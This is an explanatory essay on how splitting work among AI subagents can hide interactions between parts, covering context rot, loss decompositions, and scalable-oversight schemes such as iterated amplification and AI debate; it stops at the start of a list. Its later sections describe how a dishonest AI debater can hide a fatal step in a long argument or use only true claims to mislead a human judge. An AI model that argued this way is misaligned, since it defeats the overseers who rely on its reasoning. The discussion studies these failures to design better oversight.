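# How dividing a problem among AI agents can hide the interactions between its parts

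## Why tasks are divided, and what an interaction between parts is

Many AI systems handle a large task by dividing it among several agents. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web search or a file editor, reads the result and chooses its next action. One agent splits the task, others work on the pieces, and their results are then combined. This lets AI systems take on work that is too large for one agent, but an agent can do its piece correctly while a different agent has a fact that would change the conclusion.

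The main agent divides the task, briefs the other agents and receives their results. Developers also call it the orchestrator, the lead agent or the parent. A subagent receives one part of the task and works in a limited context of its own. Context is the text and data that an agent can see while working, including its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the output of its tools. Developers measure context in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The AI company Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text. The merge step combines the partial results into one answer or product.

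### A run from division to merge

In *Subagents*, the software developer Simon Willison reproduces a small run from work on his own website. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to highlight the changed characters in a darker colour when the site displays differences between two versions of a page. The main agent began by writing a brief that asked a subagent to find the page templates, the Python code that computes the differences, any related JavaScript, and the styling rules. The subagent searched the code for a few seconds and returned a summary with file names and line numbers, which was enough for the main agent to start editing.

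Larger runs repeat this exchange with several subagents, often at the same time. By default, little passes between the agents. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, a subagent starts with its own standing instructions, the project's instruction file, its tools and the brief. It does not receive the main agent's conversation or tool results, and it returns only its final message. In a typical case, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The main agent combines the summaries and may shorten them again in its answer, so a fact that one subagent finds can be left out of either the subagent's summary or the final answer.

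Some systems loosen these limits. Anthropic's toolkit allows a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the main conversation, and it lets some subagents send each other messages. Other systems add information to the brief. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a research system that turns a branch of mathematical physics into proofs a computer can check. Its main agent can attach a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples, or a memo from an agent that explored the problem earlier. Its subagents otherwise have no access to the main agent's conversation.

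### Reasons for dividing

The most obvious reason to divide a task is its size. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for a model released in September 2026, lists one million, which is roughly 2,500 pages at Anthropic's conversion rate. A large company's records or source code can exceed that. The work also fills the window, because every opened file and failed search stays in the context unless something removes it.

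Models also tend to get worse before the context window is full, which developers call context rot. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points in accuracy, though one model lost nothing. Theloss depends heavily on the kind of work. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models and found that recall of a stated fact held up fairly well as inputs grew, but performance dropped by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens on tasks where a model had to follow a long series of changes or infer a pattern from many observations. In one of those tasks, which is directly relevant to divided work, the model reads a sequence of real software changes and must identify two that conflict because they are in the wrong order. The models included GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus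 4.8, which newer releases have since overtaken. The researchers also told the models not to write code to solve the change-tracking tasks, though agents can often do so in practice.

Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested five small open models. Retrieval accuracy stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 with neutral filler, but fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 when the filler had the same format as the evidence. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) points to the number of dependent steps. In its experiments, each doubling of that number cut the odds of success by a little over a third, and by half when the researchers compressed the context.

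These accounts have different implications for dividing a task. If rival statements cause the problem, a subagent with a clean context should help. If long chains of steps cause it, division helps only where it shortens the chain. The summaries subagents return are also themselves a form of compression.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried subagents as a remedy for context rot, with mixed results. Average accuracy on three search benchmarks rose from 54.4% to 64.9% with the model Qwen3.5. With GLM-4.7 it rose from 51.8% to 57.5%, but GLM-4.7 reached 60.4% without subagents by summarising its own context whenever that grew past a set length. Xia and colleagues attribute the gains to persistence. The shorter contexts held fewer traces of failed searches, and the models gave up less often and searched more. On one benchmark,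 Qwen3.5 made 57 tool calls per question with subagents and 22 without.

Tasks are also divided for speed. Subagents running in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, so a code review can check style, security and test coverage at the same time. This works only if no piece has to be finished before another can start. UT Austin's course slides *Parallel subagents* describe an Anthropic experiment in which sixteen agents wrote a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) of about 100,000 lines in two weeks. When the agents tried to build the Linux operating system with it, all sixteen hit the same bug. The extra agents did not help until the engineers changed the test so that different agents worked on different failing files.

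Anthropic's documentation lists two smaller benefits: each subagent can be given specialised instructions, and the tools it can use can be restricted. The last reason comes from research on AI oversight. A person who cannot check a whole program or a long chain of reasoning may still be able to check one step, so some proposals for supervising AI divide the checking as well as the work. These proposals draw on factored cognition, the idea that many workers can do hard thinking together even if each sees only a small piece.

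Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises keeping work in one session when each step needs the full output of the last, or when two subagents would edit the same file. This advice is sensible if someone already knows where the dependencies are, but often nobody does when the task is divided, and finding them is part of the task.

### What an interaction is

In the compiler experiment, the engineers wanted to find which source files the new compiler was handling badly. They compiled some files with it and the rest with GCC, an established compiler they trusted, then checked whether the operating system started. According to the UT Austin slides, two files can each pass this test alone but fail together. Such a failure is an interaction, an effect that depends on two or more parts together and can't be found by examining any one of them.

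Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, describe a more ordinary case. A company wants to review its software subscriptions and decide which contracts to renew, renegotiate or cancel. Someone has to find the contracts and the spending records, learn the budget target and the notice periods, collect usage figures for each tool, put all prices on a common basis and then match cost against use. Two of the mistakes that Ritchie and colleagues imagine are these:

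- Cancelling a cheap, barely used tool closes the budget gap, but it breaks an integration that another tool depends on, and the company is keeping that other tool.
- Converting every contract to a monthly cost makes the prices comparable, but it hides the fact that one annual contract renews automatically next week.

Ritchie and colleagues were writing about a single agent working down its own tree of goals, and the mistakes are illustrations, not records of actual runs. The example also applies to several agents. Suppose a main agent gives the contracts to one subagent, the spending records to another and the usage figures to a third. The usage subagent reports that hardly anyone logs in to the cheap tool, and the spending subagent reports how much cancelling it would save. Both reports are accurate, but a recommendation to cancel the tool based on them would be wrong.

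This is a cross-cutting risk, meaning a harm or error that arises from an interaction between parts that each look acceptable alone. Some mistakes in divided work are not cross-cutting. Ritchie and colleagues also imagine a spending list that omits subscriptions employees pay for on their own cards. The spending subagent could fix this on its own by searching more thoroughly.

An interface is anything one part receives from another, passes to it or assumes about it. In the subscription review, the interfaces are easy to overlook because no one writes them down. The spending subagent passes the main agent a table of monthly costs, and the main agent assumes the table contains everything about a contract that matters to the decision. The proposal to cancel the cheap tool depends on the assumption that no other tool needs it.

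A single agent can get an interface wrong too. In one of the real runs that Ritchie and colleagues analysed, a model was rewriting a component of Element Web, a messaging program. It removed the old functions and checked that the new ones were in place, but never searched for code elsewhere that still called the old ones. Still, a single agent that has read about both tools has both facts in one context and may connect them. When the facts go to separate subagents, there may be no context that contains both.

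### Four places where an interaction can be lost

The broken integration can go unnoticed at four points. Suppose the tool the company is keeping is its invoicing system, which receives orders through the cheap tool.

The interaction can be lost when the task is divided, because no part covers it. The three briefs cover renewal dates, costs and logins, and none covers which tools exchange data. Every subagent then completes its job, but nobody opens the settings page that shows the connection. Ritchie and colleagues include a step in their breakdown of the task for odd cases, such as a rarely used tool that supports a critical integration. A main agent that drops this step, or assigns it to no one, creates the gap. Covering every possible connection takes a lot of work, since a company with 40 subscriptions has 780 pairs of tools.

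A subagent can also see its piece of the interaction and fail to report it. The usage subagent opens the cheap tool's dashboard and notices that nearly all the activity comes from a service account, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. Its task is to find how many employees use each tool, so it reports only the human logins, and the main agent has no way to notice that anything is missing. Ritchie and colleagues also list this kind of omission, again for a single agent. The omission is reasonable from the subagent's position, because a short summary has to leave out most of what the subagent read, and it must choose what to include without knowing what the others have found.

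In other cases the main agent receives both pieces of information but does not connect them when it merges the reports. The usage report mentions that the cheap tool feeds orders to the invoicing system, the spending report lists the tool first among possible savings, and the main agent recommends cancelling the tool and keeping the invoicing system. The main agent can overlook the renewal date in the same way. One report gives the date, another gives a monthly price, and the main agent ranks the contracts by price and schedules the renegotiation for next month, when the contract will already have renewed.

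Finally, the combined result may go untested. The company could switch off the cheap tool for a day and see what stops working, or check that each tool it is keeping still has what it needs. Switching the tool off can expose the broken integration even if no one suspected it, so testing can catch failures in the briefs, the reports and the merge. The UT Austin slides tell students to rerun the whole system's tests after every merged batch, because each worker's own tests can pass while the combination fails. Such tests suit software, but a written recommendation often has no equivalent and is first really tested when the company cancels the tool.

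The four problems need different fixes. Better briefs won't help if the main agent overlooks a conflict between two reports already in its context, and merging the reports more carefully can't recover a fact that the usage subagent never reported.

One proposed repair is a separate "tension-extraction" step (not an established term), which lists conflicts and dependencies between partial results before or during the merge. In the subscription review, it would compare the three reports and note, for instance, that cancelling the cheap tool cuts off orders to an invoicing system the company means to keep. The step most directly affects the merge, and it can use only the subagents' reports unless it can question the subagents or reopen their sources.

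## When theory says a task can be divided without loss

Suppose two workers have to find the second-smallest number in a list, and each sees half of it. The first has 3, 9 and 14, and the second has 5, 7 and 20, so the answer is 5. If each worker returns the second-smallest number in its own half, the main agent receives 9 and 7 and cannot work out the answer. If the second worker had held 6, 7 and 20, the main agent would have received the same two numbers, but the answer would have been 6. If each worker instead returns its two smallest numbers, the main agent receives 3, 9, 5 and 7 and can pick out 5. This works however the list is split, because the two smallest numbers in the whole list are always among the two smallest in their own halves.

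Both workers do their jobs correctly in the failed version, but information is lost because of what the main agent asked them to report. The same thing happened in the subscription review, where the usage subagent counted only human logins. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar task, where a planning model turns a request for the second-smallest number into a request for the two smallest numbers in each piece.

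### Three sources of loss

Xu and colleagues trace the loss in a divided system to three sources. Their method compares four scores on the same task:

- F is the score of the correct answer.
- A is the score if every worker returns the best report its format allows and the best available merge combines them.
- B is the score if the reports are still the best possible but the system's own merge step combines them.
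- C is the score the system really gets, with its own workers and its own merge step.

The system keeps a share C/F of the ideal score, which Xu and colleagues call its fidelity. Because A and B cancel, this share is a product of three others:

C/F = A/F × B/A × C/B

A/F is the task term, the share of the score that remains after the division itself. B/A is the merge term and C/B is the worker term. If F, A, B and C are 100, 90, 72 and 54, the terms are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, and their product is 0.54. The negative natural logarithm of each term is a loss, and the losses add. In this example they are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.288, for a total of 0.616.

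This is arithmetic and holds for any system with scores above zero, so it predicts nothing by itself, but it helps show which repairs can work. Better workers can raise the worker term and a better merge can raise the merge term, but neither changes the task term, which depends on what the reports can carry. In the number task, a format with room for only one number per worker limits the average score however good the models are.

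It is less clear which term should include the loss from a badly worded brief. If the format has room for two numbers and the main agent asks for the wrong one, the formula counts the loss in the worker term, even though the worker followed its instructions. Xu and colleagues attribute the effect of better-coordinated prompts in their experiments to the merge. It seems more natural to treat the brief as part of the format, which puts the loss in the task term.

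### When dividing beats a single model

Xu and colleagues then sort long tasks into three regimes:

- All the losses are negligible, as when a model looks up one stored value. Dividing the task does little harm and brings little benefit.
- The task loss dominates, which they call the "silo effect". The answer depends on relations between pieces that the reports don't carry, and better models cannot lift the score past that limit. Guessing the name of a masked character from a long script was their example.
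- The loss from length dominates, which they call "brain fog". A single model does so badly on the whole input that dividing it pays.

They also argue, in their Proposition 3.1, that a divided system must have a smaller loss than a single model once the input is long enough, under two assumptions. The first is that the single model's loss per token rises without limit as the input gets longer. The second is that the divided system works on pieces of a fixed size, and that its loss per piece, including overhead, stays below some constant. Its total loss then grows at most in proportion to the length of the input, while the single model's grows faster.

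The proposition is about which system does better, and the better system can still lose most of the ideal score. As an invented example, suppose a loss of x leaves a fraction e^(−x) of the ideal score. Let the single model's loss be 0.001 times the square of the length in thousands of tokens, and let the divided system's loss be 0.02 per thousand tokens. At 20,000 tokens, both keep 67% of the ideal score. At 40,000, the divided system keeps 45% and the single model 20%. At 100,000, the divided system keeps only 14% and the single model almost nothing.

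Both assumptions are also stronger than they look. Guessing on a test with four answer options scores about 25%, so the loss can't exceed about 1.39 and can't keep growing with length. The assumption about the single model can therefore hold only over lengths where the model's score is still falling. The assumption about the divided system also covers the task loss, so it requires interactions between pieces to stay manageable. If every pair of pieces had the same chance of hiding an important interaction, the loss per piece would rise with the number of pieces, and the proof would no longer apply.

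Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model a chain of steps in which an agent either carries its whole history forward or hands a summary to a fresh agent. Later steps fail more often without the full history. If an agent's accuracy doesn't fall as its context fills, one agent always does at least as well as several. Anchan and Sen argue that this assumption explains much of the disagreement between published theorems, since the results in favour of a single agent depend on it.

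If accuracy does fall as the context grows, dividing the task helps only when a fresh context avoids more loss than the handoff causes. In Anchan and Sen's illustration, an agent reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. A single agent is better for up to 21 transactions, and a chain of agents that hands over after every transaction is better from 22. Raising the handoff loss from 0.02 to 0.05 moves that point to 52. Anchan and Sen also show that division can help without the ever-faster decline that Xu and colleagues assume. Even if accuracy levels off in long contexts, dividing a long enough task is better when the total loss that a fresh agent avoids over its run exceeds the loss from one handoff.

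This model's main weakness for studying interactions is that it assigns the same penalty to every handoff. In the subscription review, most handoffs might do almost no harm, while the one that drops a renewal date ruins the recommendation.

### What the reports have to carry

An agent's report can be accurate and still be useless when combined with others. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of an order for an electrical connector that comes in two equally common types. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If each is asked for the probability that the two match, it correctly answers 50%, whichever type it saw. Someone who combined these answers still couldn't tell whether the right connector arrived, but could if each agent had reported the type instead.

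Chu and Shen measure what such reports lose as I(Y; U | S, P), where Y is the outcome, U is all the workers' private evidence, S is what everybody already knows and P is the set of probabilities they report. This is how much information about the outcome the evidence would still add for someone who has the reports. In the connector example it equals one bit, which is the entire uncertainty. It is zero when the workers' observations are independent given the outcome and the shared information, as with sensors whose random errors are independent. The probabilities are then enough, provided that whoever combines them counts the shared information only once.

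The example is a reason to ask workers for facts instead of verdicts, but a worker may hold too many facts to send. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent has a manual of yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry matters. With 64 entries, the agent with the manual must send on the order of 64 bits to be reliable if it reports first. If the other agent asks about an entry first, the question takes six bits and the answer takes one. A subagent that writes a summary without knowing what the other subagents need is in the same position as the agent that reports first. Letting the main agent ask follow-up questions can fix this with little extra communication, but only if it knows what to ask.

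The main agent can also look for conflicts by comparing the reports it has. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) treats an agent as knowing a fact if the fact is true in every situation that would look the same to that agent. By this definition, a main agent that receives all the workers' outputs can know, without further communication, whatever those outputs jointly determine, but it can't know anything they leave open unless it has another source.

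In Banu's example, three subagents work in parallel to assess a vendor's legal terms, security and cost. Each takes eight minutes, and assigning and combining the work takes two, so the assessment takes 10 minutes instead of 24. Cross-checking the three reports adds little communication. Now suppose the legal report includes a requirement that customer data stay in Europe, but the vendor keeps its backups in Ohio. The coordinator can spot the conflict if the security report includes the location of the backups, but not if it mentions only that they are encrypted.

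In a related result, Banu proves that parallel work loses quality when two situations look identical to a worker but call for different actions because of something in another worker's part. The usage subagent faces this problem if it must recommend whether to cancel the cheap tool, since the number of employees who log in may be the same whether or not the invoicing system depends on the tool.

"Knowing" in this sense assumes that an agent draws every conclusion its information supports, but a real model can have two conflicting reports in its context and miss the conflict. Banu allows for imperfect review in a separate theorem about errors. If three workers each err 10% of the time, the combined result is faulty 27.1% of the time, and a reviewer that catches half the errors lowers this to 14.3%. But that theorem assumes that errors are independent and occur within the workers' own subtasks,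 so it doesn't cover cases where every output is correct and the combination is wrong.

### Where to make the cut

Where the main agent divides a task determines what has to pass between the parts. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents this with a dependency graph, in which each point is a step an agent takes. An arrow runs from an earlier step to a later one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would make the later action noticeably worse. A bridge edge is an arrow whose removal would split the graph into separate pieces. Yuan and colleagues propose giving those pieces to different agents, because only one step's result has to cross each bridge edge.

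In steps 1 to 3 of the subscription review, an agent reads the contracts, finds the matching invoices and works out monthly prices. In steps 4 to 6, it ranks the tools by price, picks the contracts to renegotiate and drafts a schedule. Within each group, every step uses the ones before it. The arrow from step 3 to step 4 would be a bridge if the later group needed only the price table from step 3. But the schedule also needs the renewal dates from step 1, so a second arrow runs from step 1 to step 6, and neither arrow is a bridge. A cut after step 3 loses the dates unless someone passes them on.

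Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting at a bridge never raises the total context cost, which counts the text of each step once for every later step that has to carry it. Suppose the price table really is the only link between the first three steps and the last three, and each step adds 1,000 tokens. A single agent carries nothing at step 1, 1,000 tokens at step 2 and so on up to 5,000 at step 6, for a total of 15,000. With a cut at the bridge, each agent carries 3,000 tokens of its own history, and the second also carries the price table through three steps, for a total of 9,000. The total falls because a single agent would have carried the price table through those steps anyway, along with the text of steps 1 and 2.

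This lemma is about cost and does not guarantee a good answer. It also assumes that no agent compresses its context and that someone knows the whole graph. Nobody knows the graph when the main agent divides the task, because the arrows depend on steps that no agent has taken yet, so the main agent has to guess where the bridges are. Yuan and colleagues' system for predicting bridges reached an F1 score of 0.66 on one benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. F1 combines the share of predicted bridges that are real with the share of real bridges found, and its maximum is 1.

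In one reported case, agents had to build the game Doom for a simulated processor. The predicted graph left out the link between the simulator's memory layout and the build settings. One agent kept adjusting other settings while another kept rebuilding and testing, and neither could finish.

Yuan and colleagues write in their abstract that subagents tend to benefit "sparse bridge-edge structures", but in their results they report more bridge edges in tasks that are easy to separate, such as research, and fewer in programming tasks. These statements are compatible if "sparse" refers to the dependencies and not to the number of bridges. Six steps in a simple chain have five arrows, and all five are bridges. If every step depends on every earlier step, there are 15 arrows and no bridges, because removing any one arrow leaves another route. A task with few dependencies can therefore have many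 bridges. Its parts can't always run at the same time, though, since each step in a chain has to wait for the one before.

The graph can also miss a dependency, because it is defined by deleting one step at a time. If the renewal date appears in both the contract and the invoice, deleting either step alone does no harm, so the date doesn't produce an arrow from either step to the schedule. Dividing the task so that the schedule is separated from both steps would still lose the date.

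Software engineers had to decide where to divide a problem long before AI agents existed. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists the rotations alphabetically. Parnas thought most programmers would divide it by processing step into input, rotation, sorting and output. These parts all rely on the same format for storing text, so changing how the program packs characters into memory means changing every part.

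In Parnas's alternative, each part hides a design decision from the others. For example, one part stores the text, and the others call it to get a particular character. They don't depend on the storage format, so changing it affects only the part that stores the text. Both divisions could produce the same finished program, but they differ in how much the people working on one part need to know about the others.

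The subscription review can also be divided in two ways. Dividing it by type of record can separate the renewal dates from the prices. Giving each subagent everything about one group of tools keeps the dates and prices together, but a connection between tools in different groups is still split between subagents. Parnas also judged his two divisions against a list of decisions that were likely to change, and a main agent with an unfamiliar task may have no such list.

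### How many interactions there could be

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. With n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Going from 10 parts to 20 therefore increases the number of pairs from 45 to 190 and the number of triples from 120 to 1,140.

Triples matter because some conflicts don't show up in any pair. If three subagents each propose to spend $40,000 from a budget of $100,000, any two proposals fit, but all three together exceed it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a related formal proof that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, if it requires a capability from each of them. A graph that links capabilities only in pairs can't represent that requirement. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) notes that software engineers already test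 for faults that only particular combinations of settings trigger.

These are counts of possible interactions, and in many systems few of them matter. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends only on their overall state.

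Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, well-insulated walls between the rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within each room reach nearly the same temperature after a few hours, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperatures will change.

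A single reading per room is a very short report, but it loses almost nothing because the other rooms respond only to the average. A subagent's summary is safe in this situation. The link between the cheap tool and the invoicing system, however, shows up in one service account among many logins, so a total or an average hides it.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were "vanishingly few" among all those one could imagine, but far from rare in nature. A later commentary, also titled *The architecture of complexity*, says Simon hoped that connections outside the hierarchy matter less. Simon knew that a hierarchical description can omit these connections. An outline, for example, can show how the major parts relate to each other and how the pieces within each part relate, but detailed information about how a piece of one part relates to a piece of another "has no place in the outline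 and is likely to be lost". A main agent that gives each subagent one heading of an outline risks losing the same information.

### How often each case occurs

We can't tell from theory how many real tasks fall into each of Xu and colleagues' regimes. The regimes compare losses that nobody can observe directly, because nobody knows the best possible reports or merge for a real task. Xu and colleagues estimate how strongly the pieces depend on each other from the gap between the divided system's results and a single model's, so they have to run both systems first. They did this for six tasks that they chose and adapted themselves, which are not a sample of the work people give to agents.

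Simon's view that nearly decomposable systems are common doesn't supply the missing number either. According to a reader's notes, *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)* also suggests that complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape observation, because analysing them would exceed people's capacity for memory and computation. Counts of divided tasks could have a similar bias. If every subagent succeeds and nobody tests the combined result, the records will show a task that divided cleanly, even if an interaction was lost.

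## Supervising a whole by checking one step at a time

Proposals to divide the checking of an AI system's work build on factored cognition, which the research organisation Ought studied. Its *Factored Cognition* describes the idea as solving hard problems through small contributions from "individual agents who don't know the big picture".

Ought asks readers to imagine that they have 15 minutes to answer a question and can give as many as 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer arrives immediately. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, there can be 10,000 workers at the second level and a million at the third. Nobody knows which tasks they still couldn't do.

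In the subscription review, a worker at the third level might notice that software, not staff, uses the cheap tool. The person at the top learns this only if both workers in between pass it on, and each of them is answering a narrower question.

Ought's tutorial, also called *Factored Cognition*, contrasts supervising the steps of a system's reasoning with supervising only its final results. A supervisor who switches off the cheap tool for a day is testing a result. The result of an economic policy decision may take years to arrive, so a supervisor who wants to correct the system sooner has to check the steps.

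### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses this idea to train a model on questions that no human can answer or grade alone. A human receives a hard question, asks several copies of the current model subquestions, and uses their replies to write an answer. The model then learns to predict the answers that the human and the copies produce together. The improved model replaces the old one as the human's assistant, and the cycle repeats.

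At first the model answers at random, so the human can answer only easy questions. The model learns to copy those answers, and the human can then use its help to answer slightly harder questions. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the human divides questions and combines the answers.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five small computational tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled answers. However, a hand-written program divided the questions, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show "whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

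In one example, someone asks for the largest risks in carrying out a hundred-page design document. The human looks at small parts of the document and keeps dividing the question until each piece depends only on isolated facts. If a risk comes from a fact on page 12 combined with another on page 80, it could be missed unless someone asks a question that covers both.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that solving a problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They add that the trained model may learn to consider it as a whole even when the human divided it. But the model is still trained on answers from the divided process, so if the team's answer leaves out a risk, the model learns to leave it out too.

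### Debate

In Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018), two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and each model is trained to win. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather, but if both debaters choose their best arguments, this one line of dispute is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates debate to factored cognition because both reduce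 a hard question to something a person can manage.

Irving and colleagues also give the example of counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice divides that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime.

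In theory, debates like this can settle a very large class of problems with very little work from the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this work as the number of bits of the transcript the judge must inspect, and finds that few are needed even for complex problems. The debaters are the weak point, because Bob has to know which half of the range Alice miscounted, and Irving and colleagues' proof assumes he has unlimited computing power to find out.

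### The assumption behind both schemes

Amplification and debate both assume that correct answers to the parts produce a correct answer to the whole. It follows that an error in the whole must show up as an error in some part. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, write the assumption as a formula:

M(x, y, z) = L(x) whenever zᵢ = L(yᵢ) for every i

Here x is the question, y is the list of subquestions, z is the list of their answers, L gives the correct answer to any question, and M is the rule that combines the answers. In the prime example, M is addition, so the assumption holds.

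Suppose an agent argues that the company should cancel the cheap tool because it costs $200 a month, only three employees log in, and the contract allows cancellation this month. All three statements are true, but the conclusion is wrong because the invoicing system receives its orders through the tool. The agent's argument relies on the rule "cancel if all three hold", which breaks the assumption.

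### Long arguments with one false step

The best-known objection to debate does not challenge this assumption. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates on physics problems with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which the paper calls an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong, even the one who wrote the argument.

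Barnes and Christiano show how to build one in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, either the implication (if A is true) or A itself. A similar construction splits each assertion into two more, and exactly one of the four is false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions, of which one is false.

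If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who inspects 10 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. The judge would need to inspect 500 steps to have a 50% chance. Passing the 10-step inspection is also very weak evidence that an argument is sound, because a sound argument always passes and the flawed one passes 99% of the time. A judge who initially thought the argument was 50% likely to be sound should raise that to only about 50.3%.

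The judge does much better if an argument can fail only when many of its steps are wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, 10 inspections find at least one about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them, and that the problem may limit amplification as well as debate.

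Barnes and Christiano couldn't find a general way for a judge to tell a dishonest argument with a hidden flaw from an honest one that is long and fragile. The obvious defence is to demand that the critic point to the flaw, but a dishonest critic can also say that an honest argument must contain an error somewhere.

### Arguments in which every step is true

A judge with enough time can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument by checking all 1,000 steps. But the same judge could check every statement in the case for cancelling the cheap tool and find nothing wrong, because the flaw is in something the case leaves out. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only single requests cannot detect intent that is spread over many harmless-looking ones.

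The judge could require the agent to state what it left out, for instance that no tool the company is keeping depends on a tool it plans to cancel. That statement is false, so the error is now in a part that someone can check. It may still be hard to find. If one of the 780 pairs of tools has a harmful connection, checking 10 pairs at random finds it 1.3% of the time. Only 39 pairs include the cheap tool, and checking 10 of those finds the connection 26% of the time. Someone also has to think of asking about connections.

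Barnes and Christiano ran into a related problem they call misleading implications, in which a dishonest debater makes only true claims that together suggest something false. The opponent has to pick one claim to dispute, but none of them is wrong. Their solution is to add a question to each round about what answer the claims really support, and to let the opponent pursue that question instead. An opponent who knows about the invoicing system could use this question to bring it up, but the solution doesn't help if neither debater knows about the system.

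### Prover-estimator debate

Theorists first tried to avoid obfuscated arguments by having debaters write everything out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing, but the debaters have to spell out the full argument in steps a human could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to arguments that the debaters unfold only where they disagree. Their protocol gives the two models different jobs:

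1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for the answer, and Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from it agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. A random draw from those probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the combining rule turns the marks into a verdict on the claim. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other.
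5. Alice picks one subclaim and the process repeats. In the last round a human judgment replaces the random draw.

Bob no longer has to find the false step. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with four subclaims, one of them is false, and neither model can tell which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 75%, and adds that exactly one subclaim is false. These estimates are consistent with each other, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. If she picks a subclaim and says that 75% is too low, the human finds it true three times in four, and she gains 0.25 each time. Otherwise she loses 0.75, so she breaks even on average.

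A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against an honest Alice whose four subclaims are all true. She then gains 0.25 whichever subclaim she picks. With 100 subclaims she would gain only 0.01, so a fragile honest argument is hard to reward.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add a stability condition. A division of a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer changes with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be reversed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If all q steps have to be true for the claim to hold, ρ is q.

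They prove two results for a debate with d rounds. First, if Alice is honest and has a stable division whose subclaims she can all answer, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does. Second, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her expected payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. The second result holds even when she uses unstable divisions full of unanswerable subclaims.

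There are some important limits:

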